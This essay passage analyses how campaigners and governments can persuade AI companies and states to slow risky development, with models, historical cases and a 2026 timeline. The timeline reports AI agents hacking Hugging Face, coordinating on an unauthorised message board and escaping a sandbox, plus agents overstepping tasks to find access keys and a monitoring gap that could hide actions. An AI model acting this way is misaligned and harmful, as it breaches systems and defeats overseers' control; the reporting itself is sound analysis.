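The actor's expected loss is the product of the danger (p), the chance that the rival holds back (1 − q) and the weight of the catastrophe (L), plus the penalty (F) and the loss of reputation (R). Raising L from 500 to 800 therefore adds only 1.2 to the expected loss if the actor puts the risk at 2%, but 4.8 if it puts the risk at 8%. A moral appeal, which raises L, works best on an actor that already believes in the danger, while a penalty of 4 adds 4 whatever the actor believes.

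Multiplication also makes a campaign fragile, because one small factor makes the whole product small. Suppose campaigners persuade the actor that AI is so powerful that every rival will want it, and this raises q from 80% to 95%. The chance that the rival holds back, as the actor sees it, falls from 20% to 5%, and the effect of changing beliefs and values also falls to a quarter of what it was. Only the penalty keeps its full effect. In this example, the three measures together fail once the actor thinks a rival is more than about 91% likely to race.

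A safer substitute reduces what the actor loses by stopping. If it provides half of the benefit without the danger, the actor gives up 5 instead of 10, and a penalty that was too small before is now enough.

### When a fine weakens conscience

The decision rule treats the measures as independent, so under this rule a fine can never make an actor more likely to proceed. But a payment or penalty sometimes weakens an existing moral motive, which economists call crowding out. For example, the actor that has come to believe in the danger and to care more about it has a cost of 12.8, so it stops. A regulator then adds a fine of 1. If the executives start to think of the risk as something they have paid for, and L drops back to 500, the cost falls to 9 and the actor proceeds. The fine would have to exceed 4.8 to deter the actor more strongly than before.

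The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by four o'clock. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when a parent was at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres rose from an average of 8 a week to 16. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but the average over the next four weeks was 19. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to 8.

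The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents did not know what would happen if they came late too often, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine to expect nothing worse than a charge of 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the centres abolished it. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) got the same result in ten centres, this time with records for each family. Lateness increased most in the families that had already been late most often. This fits the second explanation rather well, since those families had the most to learn about how much lateness the centres would tolerate.

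A token fine may deter less than an unspecified threat, because a developer that fears losing its licence to operate may relax when it learns that the law allows at most $1 million per violation.

Other studies found that fines worked as intended. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents in 2013, and the monthly number of late pick-ups fell from about 159 to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, credit how the town designed and introduced the fine. Parents helped to design it, and the town explained it by describing the trouble lateness caused the staff. The amount rose with the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study compared one year with the next in a single town, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*,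 described the Haifa situation to people online and asked what they would do. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, though they may not know how they would behave after a long working day.

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a review of fifty experiments, is the most useful guide to these conflicting results. Crowding out was more common, but some incentives strengthened moral motives instead. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that the effect depends on what the incentive means to the person who faces it. An incentive can reveal what the person imposing it wants, suggest that the matter is a business transaction, make people feel controlled, or change what they learn to value over time.

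In one of the experiments, an investor handed money to a partner, who decided how much to give back. When the investor demanded most of the gains and threatened a fine, partners returned 22% of what they could have kept. When the investor chose not to threaten, they returned 60%. But when the investor asked for no more than half, the threat made no significant difference. Fines also worked well in group experiments when the person who imposed them had to pay to do so and had nothing to gain. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes contrast Haifa with Ireland, which put a small tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002. Use of the bags fell by 94% in two weeks. The Irish government had run a publicity campaign beforehand, and shoppers had to choose a bag in front of other people. In Haifa, the notice on the board gave no reason for the fine.

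A penalty on an AI developer is therefore less likely to backfire if it comes from a regulator that has no stake in the race and explains what harm the penalty is meant to prevent. A fine that a competitor lobbied for resembles the greedy investor's threat. Crowding out also does the least damage when a company has little conscience to begin with, so a campaigner can recommend fines more freely against an indifferent company than against a careful one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reject the conclusion that governments should use fewer incentives. An incentive that is weaker than expected may need to be larger, just as a doctor may prescribe a bigger dose of a drug that turns out to be weak.

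Most of these experiments involved individuals and small sums. A fine may displace less guilt in a board that answers to shareholders than in a parent, but nobody has tested this by running the Haifa experiment on companies.

### How governments saved the ozone layer

The campaign behind the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful to combine nearly all of these measures. In 1974, before anyone had observed any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

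American consumers bought fewer spray cans before their government acted, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in its sprays in 1975. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays three years later. Sprays were the easy part because other propellants were available and cheap. There was no good substitute for the CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for a substitute during the 1970s. It gave up around 1981, when the new Reagan administration made further regulation look unlikely. Substitutes would cost far more than CFCs, so without regulation nobody would have a reason to buy them. DuPont resumed the search in 1986, when governments were negotiating limits. The threat of a law therefore did a lot to create the substitute, which in turn made a stricter law acceptable.

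In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. Two years later, 24 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, although researchers had not yet proved that CFCs had caused the loss. In March 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont that it had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if they turned out to endanger health, but its chairman refused. Less than two weeks later a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over populated northern countries as well, and before the month was out DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The senators had appealed to a public promise, the panel had removed the company's excuse for not keeping it, and DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes.

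The treaty gave each country evidence that others would act too. It could take effect only once at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it, so no government had to act alone. Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell CFCs, so staying out became less attractive.

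China and India objected that they were poor, wanted refrigerators and had done little of the damage. In 1990 the members set up a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer above Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

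The conditions for this success were very favorable, which matters to anyone hoping to copy it. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that these figures explain much of the American enthusiasm for the treaty. Each tonne of CFCs added to the damage, so cutting emissions helped even if a rival kept emitting. Under the decision rule, by contrast, one catastrophe is as bad as two, and a reckless rival can cancel out most of what an actor achieves by stopping.

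Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

### Libya's bargain and its aftermath

Libya spent years supporting terrorist groups and seeking nuclear and chemical weapons. In 1999 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. In August 2003 Libya agreed to compensate the families. On 19 December it announced that it would abandon its weapons programmes and admit inspectors.

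President George W. Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, attributed Libya's disarmament to the invasion of Iraq. Cheney pointed out that Libya's announcement came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya under President Clinton, said Libyan disarmament had not required a war. Libya's prime minister said his government had studied its own interests.

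In *Who “Won” Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock try to settle the argument by comparing three phases of American pressure. The first, under Ronald Reagan, failed. The United States imposed sanctions and bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in 1986, but European countries kept buying Libyan oil, and the Lockerbie bombing followed two years later. The second phase, from 1989 to 1998, had mixed results. The United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992, which were harder for Libya to get around. Gaddafi still refused to send the Lockerbie suspects to Britain or America, and handed them over only after both countries accepted a trial in the Netherlands.

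The third phase succeeded. American, British and Libyan officials talked in secret from 1999, and each side could see what it would get for each concession. In the Lockerbie settlement, for example, Libya offered up to $10 million for each victim: $4 million when the United Nations lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when Washington took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

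Jentleson and Whytock attribute the difference to three features of the strategy. First, the demand must be in proportion to the pressure, and they treat the step from changing a government's policy to changing the government itself as a crucial threshold. Second, the target must believe that it will get the promised benefits if, and only if, it complies. Third, it must believe that refusing will bring it harm. The outcome also depends on influential people inside the target country, who can either pass foreign pressure on to the ruler or shield him from it. By the late 1990s Libya's oil industry badly needed foreign investment and equipment, so some influential Libyans had good reason to want a deal.

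Comparing phases within Libya is better than looking only at the success, since the same ruler was in power throughout. But a lot else changed between 1988 and 2003, and the invasion of Iraq may have hurried a decision that was already likely. Success is also unusual. Jentleson and Whytock cite a count by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin in which such pressure worked in 32% of cases.

The bargain looked much worse eight years later. Libyans rose against Gaddafi in 2011, a NATO-led coalition bombed his forces, and rebels killed him in October. Common Dreams (2013) reported that North Korea felt vindicated in building a nuclear weapon. Iranian hard-liners were using the Libyan example to argue against any concessions in nuclear talks. Libya had been far from having a bomb in 2003, so keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi, and Iran did accept limits in 2015. Still, a ruler considering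 disarmament now has to ask what the next government in Washington will do, which became harder to predict when the United States withdrew from the agreement with Iran in 2018.

The same problem can arise with companies. If campaigners promise to end a boycott if a laboratory cancels a model, but then start another boycott over something else, the next laboratory will have less reason to make a deal.

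### Could safer AI do what clean energy did?

In the ozone case, a substitute let companies stop without losing their customers. Wood (2025), in *An audacious singularity analogy*, hopes for something similar in AI. He argues that pleading with people to burn less coal achieves little while clean energy costs more, but they switch happily once it becomes cheaper. Likewise, he argues, AI developers would need no pleading if they could get the benefits of advanced AI from systems that have no goals of their own and whose reasoning people can inspect. His examples include "Scientist AI", a term used by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and "Tool AI", the term Anthony Aguirre prefers.

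In the running example, if the substitute provides a share s of the benefit without the danger, the actor gives up 10 × (1 − s) by switching. With no other measures, the actor loses 2 by proceeding, so s must be more than 80%. A penalty of 4 lowers the required share to 40%, and a further reputational loss of 3 lowers it to 10%. A substitute therefore has to be nearly as good as the original if it replaces persuasion altogether, but a mediocre one can still be valuable alongside a law.

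Clean energy had an advantage here that safer AI lacks. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, but many customers want AI because it can act for them. An AI that gives excellent advice but cannot carry out tasks may satisfy a cancer researcher, but not a company that wants to replace its call centre. Safe AI systems may also be easy to convert into dangerous ones, whereas nobody can turn a solar panel into a coal plant. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people will tend to turn tools into agents because agents are more useful.

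Clean energy's record is also less encouraging than the analogy suggests. Solar power became cheap after governments subsidised it for decades, and the world still burned a record amount of coal in 2024 because demand for energy grew as well. A safer kind of AI might similarly be used alongside the dangerous kind without replacing it. Safer AI has also had little funding so far. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million, a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in a single round in February 2026.

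Wood admits that his analogy oversimplifies. He expects powerful interests to resist, and says the line between safe and dangerous systems is hard to draw. So the analogy is a good reason to fund research on substitutes and to have governments buy them, but not yet a reason to drop the other measures.

A substitute can also provide only one of a technology's benefits. Wood wants donors to fund a test of eight combined treatments on middle-aged mice, aiming to at least double their remaining lifespan. An earlier trial with four treatments fell short. He thinks success would show people who are counting on superintelligent AI to cure ageing that there is another way to do it. This would influence only those whose deciding reason for wanting such AI is ageing, and he acknowledges that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries also drive the rush to build it.

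### Giving rivals evidence of restraint

Warnings and substitutes have little effect on an actor that is sure its rival will race. Such an actor needs assurance, meaning credible evidence that if it holds back, the rival will too. Even complete assurance would only make the actor in the running example indifferent between proceeding and stopping, but an actor that puts the danger at 8% stops once it thinks the rival is less than 75% likely to proceed.

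Two such laboratories could both go ahead because each thinks the other is 80% likely to. A little evidence that the other will stop would persuade each to stop, but neither wants to provide it by stopping first. Following the example of the ozone treaty, each laboratory can promise to stop if enough of the others do, and it loses nothing if the others refuse.

A rule that binds everyone can both penalize a company and assure it that others will comply. An expected penalty of 4 on one company raises its cost from 2 to 6. If the rival faces the same penalty and becomes only 50% likely to proceed, the cost rises to 9. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment at Hokkaido University that isolates the effect of assurance. Participants contributed more to a common fund when they learned that others would be punished for holding back, though they could not be punished themselves. They seem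 to have wanted to cooperate all along, as long as nobody took advantage of them.

Askell and colleagues propose that AI companies build this kind of confidence by correcting false beliefs about the race, working together on research problems, opening more of their development to outside oversight, and rewarding those who keep to safety standards. Oversight matters most for assurance, because a company can fake enthusiasm for safety more easily than it can hide a large training run from an inspector in its data centre. Joint research is easier to start but gives weaker evidence, since a company can share its safety methods and still race.

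### An order of steps for a company

No experiment has compared different orders, so the order below is a judgement based on the cases and the arithmetic. The aim is to put cheap and reversible steps first, and to have each step make the next more effective.

1. Find out who can stop the project and which reason keeps them going.
2. Show those people, in private, evidence about their own product, and ask for one specific change. A campaigner can go public after a private talk fails, but it is hard to go back.
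3. Offer a safer version that the company could sell, if possible with a customer who has agreed to buy it.
4. Ask the main rivals for the same change, with each promise conditional on the others and an outsider to check them. The companies may need a government's approval, because of the risk of antitrust lawsuits.
5. If the company refuses, criticise it publicly through the staff, customers and investors it depends on, and say what would end the criticism.
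6. Ask a regulator to impose a penalty large enough to outweigh the benefit, and to explain the reason for it.
7. When the company complies, end the pressure promptly and say so in public.

A gentle start should involve no fine, because a small one can lead a company to think it has little to fear. It is better to keep the penalty in reserve, make sure the company knows about it, and then impose it in full.

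The order should depend on why the actor is being reckless and how much time is left. Executives who already accept the danger but fear a rival do not need another briefing, so the conditional promise should come first. If a company is about to release something that could kill many people, there is no time for private talks, so outsiders should go straight to whoever has the legal power to stop it.

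### An order of steps for a state

A government has no regulator above it and can usually survive bad publicity, so persuading it depends more on other governments.

1. Identify the officials, generals or business leaders who would gain from a change of course.
2. Limit the demand to a policy, and make clear that the government itself can stay.
3. Bring in the target's other trading partners before making any threat, so that it cannot simply buy elsewhere.
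4. Open a private channel, and exchange concessions small enough that either side could bear the loss if the other cheated.
5. Agree on inspections before asking for anything that would leave the target exposed.
6. If the talks fail, impose the prepared sanctions all at once and state the conditions for lifting them.
7. Deliver the promised benefits quickly, and write them into a law or treaty that the next government cannot easily undo.

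The United States and China are rivals in AI, and neither can easily force the other to stop, so the important steps for them are the private channel and the inspections. They have begun work on the private channel. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November. They also agreed to a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The announcement gave no starting date and left open which incidents would count and what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

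The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the United States and China had established a dialogue on AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Better testing could lower the risk on both sides, and a warning could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither gives evidence that the other side is holding back, so q may hardly change. A country also has a reason to keep quiet about an accident, because reporting it can reveal how advanced its systems are. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National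 Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, though he thought talking could still build confidence.

Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Those reporting rules may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because a government that requires its laboratories to keep records of what their systems do can show those records to inspectors if the two countries later agree on limits.

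## Checking whether behaviour has changed, and when to stop persuading

Campaigners who promise to stop pressuring a company once it complies need to know whether it has. The company's promises are weak evidence, because a company that only wants its critics to go away will make them too.

Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has really changed. If 90% of companies that have changed would sign a pledge, and 80% of those that haven't would too, a signature raises the chance only to about 33%. But if 60% of changed companies would delay a valuable product and only 10% of the others would, a delay raises the chance from 30% to 72%.

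### Four tests of real change

The best evidence is therefore an act that requires the company to give something up, provided outsiders can see how much it gave up. They also need to verify that the company did it, so someone the company does not control must be able to inspect the work and publish the findings.

The other two tests are whether the change lasts when rivals advance and whether the actor would lose something by reversing it. Suppose an actor stopped because it put the danger at 8% and thought its rival was only 70% likely to go ahead. Proceeding would have meant a loss of 12, against a benefit of 10. If the rival pulls ahead and now seems 95% likely to continue, the loss falls to 2 and the actor starts again. It would hold back only if starting again caused other losses of more than 8, such as a lost licence, a forfeited deposit or customers who leave.

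South Africa did well on most of these tests when it gave up nuclear weapons. It dismantled six finished bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let international inspectors examine its production records. Rebuilding the bombs would have been risky, because inspectors were now watching the uranium it kept. But the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so South Africa never had to stay disarmed while an enemy grew stronger.

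### How the AI companies kept their promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test models for dangers, report publicly on what the models can do, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

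The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the highest scores.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking audio and images as AI-made, but half of the companies had no models that make audio or images and mostly got credit anyway.

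The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because the average cannot exceed 21% if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 67%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Companies had promised to publish reports under just one of the eight headings, and they have good reason to keep their defences against theft secret. Scores could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents abuse from being detected.

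Wang and colleagues did not compare the companies' conduct before and after the promises, so nobody can tell from the scores whether signing changed anything. Good scores also don't guarantee good conduct. About eighteen months after the period the scores covered, agents built by OpenAI, the top scorer, broke into another company's systems.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

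The original pledge therefore did not persist. The new condition may excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also lost little by going back on the pledge, because no outsider could enforce it and investors still put new money into the company that same month.

In Anthropic's defence, a pause might achieve little if a careless rival took the lead. A company also misleads everyone if it leaves in place a promise it would not keep. Rivals and governments can plan better if they know that Anthropic will not pause alone.

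The withdrawal is also a poor guide to the company's general conduct. In the same period, it kept its limits on military use of its models, even though federal agencies stopped using the models as a result. The pledge had never involved such a public sacrifice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page with four layers of control:

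- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor that suits it. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. This is a fair question, even though her firm sells such audits and would gain from strict standards for them.

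The accord does have deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have settled their minimum standards.

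This is still better than 2023, when the White House created no means of monitoring the promises. Whether the accord can be verified will depend on what the auditors are allowed to publish. A company that goes back on its promises faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, so the best sign that the accord matters would be a company holding back a product because its auditor objected.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

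In the summer of 2026 both companies made a bigger sacrifice than signing when they stopped some of their work. This began when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. An investigation published on 26 August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, notes that OpenAI had trained models for months while they shared such a board, and found out only after the attack.

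| Date in 2026 | Evidence and pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents | OpenAI moves to contain them |
| 28 July | Staff of several AI companies publish their letter on pacing | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests, the earliest in April | |
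| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet stronger controls |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | | Anthropic says it halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| 5–11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens a probe of OpenAI | |
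| 12 September | | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gets onto the internet | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports failed internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelves the model's October release |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission confirms a probe of the AI industry, already weeks old | |

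Each of the four plausible explanations predicts different behaviour. A company that responds to new evidence should stop the activity that went wrong and restart it once it has fixed the fault. One that fears the law should act when investigators contact it, and one that fears for its reputation should act when the public finds out. A company that acts on conviction should sometimes stop when nothing has gone wrong.

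New evidence is the explanation that best fits OpenAI's August pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to a model's escape from its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test software. But OpenAI announced the pause 29 days after tracing the attack, and the staff letter and much bad publicity came in between. Legal exposure may also have played a part, since breaking into another company's computers can be a crime and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. It is also hard to see what OpenAI gave up by pausing, since it began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run.

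Anthropic's August pause closely matched its own incidents, because it stopped the kind of test in which the company's models had breached other organisations. How to interpret the pause depends on when Anthropic learned of those breaches, which is unknown. If it found out in July, the new evidence is enough to explain the pause. If it had known since April, it stopped the tests only after OpenAI's incident had made such breaches a public scandal.

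Amodei's essay came after both of these pauses, so it did not cause them. *Policy on the AI Exponential* shows that he had wanted stronger government action before the attack on Hugging Face. In September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that building AI too fast is "reckless" and that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack suggested what stronger agents might do. He thought that within six to twelve months such agents could cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

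His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic would take only the first step on its own, and that Altman said OpenAI would match it.

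Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei supported a common rule when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and that objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Since a common rule could also protect Anthropic's lead, Amodei's support for one is weak evidence of conviction. Opening the company to evaluators is better evidence, provided they can report what they find.

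OpenAI's September pause began eight days after the essay, but also on the same day that a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which puts the start at 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* mentions another embarrassment from the same period, in which agents collecting data from US government websites went beyond their tasks and found software developers' access keys on the Education Department's site.

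The public learned about both the government websites and the pause around 25 September. If OpenAI's count is right, that publicity came too late to cause the pause, although executives may have known it was coming. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also looks like a response to evidence, since it followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

New evidence therefore explains the timing and scope of the pauses better than anything else. Outsiders cannot measure the other influences separately, because a single break-in gave the companies evidence of a fault, a legal problem, bad publicity and a reason to think again within a few weeks. Internal messages might show how much each influence mattered, and so might a record of whether either company had ever paused over a fault that nobody outside knew about. An evaluator inside the company could check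 for such a pause.

### What has happened since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and told the public three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had blocked internet access from its research systems and set teams of agents to try to break out of them. The agents broke out in several ways, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they used.

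Outsiders can confirm part of this. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, whose developers released new versions and published a record of the problem. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

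OpenAI later said that the September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). It gave no figure, but 11 days is about an eighth of a three-month lead. OpenAI remained interested in dangerous capabilities after the pause. Yicai reported in early November that the company had launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model with a "critical" rating for hacking ability.

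The delay that Amodei announced at Anthropic in November was longer. It was to last at least six weeks, nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted by StanislavKrym), which is what we would expect if Anthropic acted out of conviction.

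Other details suggest that Anthropic gave something up. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These figures all come from the company. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. However, smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that they would make up for some of the lost time.

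Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day that Amodei described the delay, though a broker had also recommended them that day and they had joined an important index. If caution raises the share price, it is a less costly signal than it looks, but also easier to keep up.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances. A list of the occasions, with an outside estimate of what Anthropic gave up each time, would help to settle the disagreement.

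Another useful check is what a company asks for in private. In November Amodei said that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed. But UA.News reports that someone leaked a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill's provisions on overriding state laws.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The company wants to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improve, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. It also promised to publish regular results on a measure of how well its models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this measure differently, so outsiders will find it hard to compare their results. The proposal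 has no penalty for a company that exceeds the limit and leaves the government's role unclear.

### Signs that the change is not real

A company or government can give critics what they asked for and carry on in another way. There are four common signs of this.

The first is a new name. In 2003 the Pentagon renamed its Total Information Awareness programme, which searched personal data for signs of terrorism, and Congress then stopped paying for it. Shane Harris reported in National Journal in 2006 that parts of it had continued under other names at an office linked to the National Security Agency. Tracking a project's money, staff and computing power is therefore safer than tracking its name.

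Work can also move to somewhere that critics cannot see or do not control. After Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon still had other contractors. An AI company can hide work from critics by keeping a powerful model for internal use. According to Outlook India, Musk replied to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would protect people from its misuse, but not from a model that escapes during training, as OpenAI's did.

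A third sign is a promise to stop when everyone else does. If ten companies are each 90% likely to join, and decide independently, the chance that all ten join is only 35%. A conditional promise is worth more if, like the ozone treaty, it specifies how many others must join, what they must do and who will judge whether they have done it.

Finally, careful actors may slow down while careless ones take their place. OpenAI's researchers wanted common rules partly because of this fear. Campaigners can check for it by measuring the whole field. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AI systems above a chosen level of ability appear anywhere in a country, or in the world. If one company postpones such a system from January to July but a rival builds one in February, the system arrives only one month later.

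### Actors whom nobody can persuade in time

Persuaders have no leverage over some actors. In 1989 the cult Aum Shinrikyo murdered a lawyer who was helping its members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 it released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound. The police were cautious, partly because Aum was a registered religious organisation, and planned a raid for 22 March. The cult expected the raid and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March.

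Juergensmeyer's interviews suggest that Aum's members may have had a future to lose. But their leader, Shoko Asahara, controlled what they heard, and the cult had killed a member who wanted to leave. Persuasion might have led others to escape or talk to the police, but it could not have replaced a search of the laboratory. Each month of delay gave the cult more time to prepare.

Most executives respond to offers and threats, and employ people who can resign, so a company's stubbornness alone doesn't justify treating it like Aum. An actor belongs in the same category as Aum if it wants the harm, or if it hides its preparations, breaks its promises and does not react when continuing becomes more damaging to it.

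### Can anything except law be enough?

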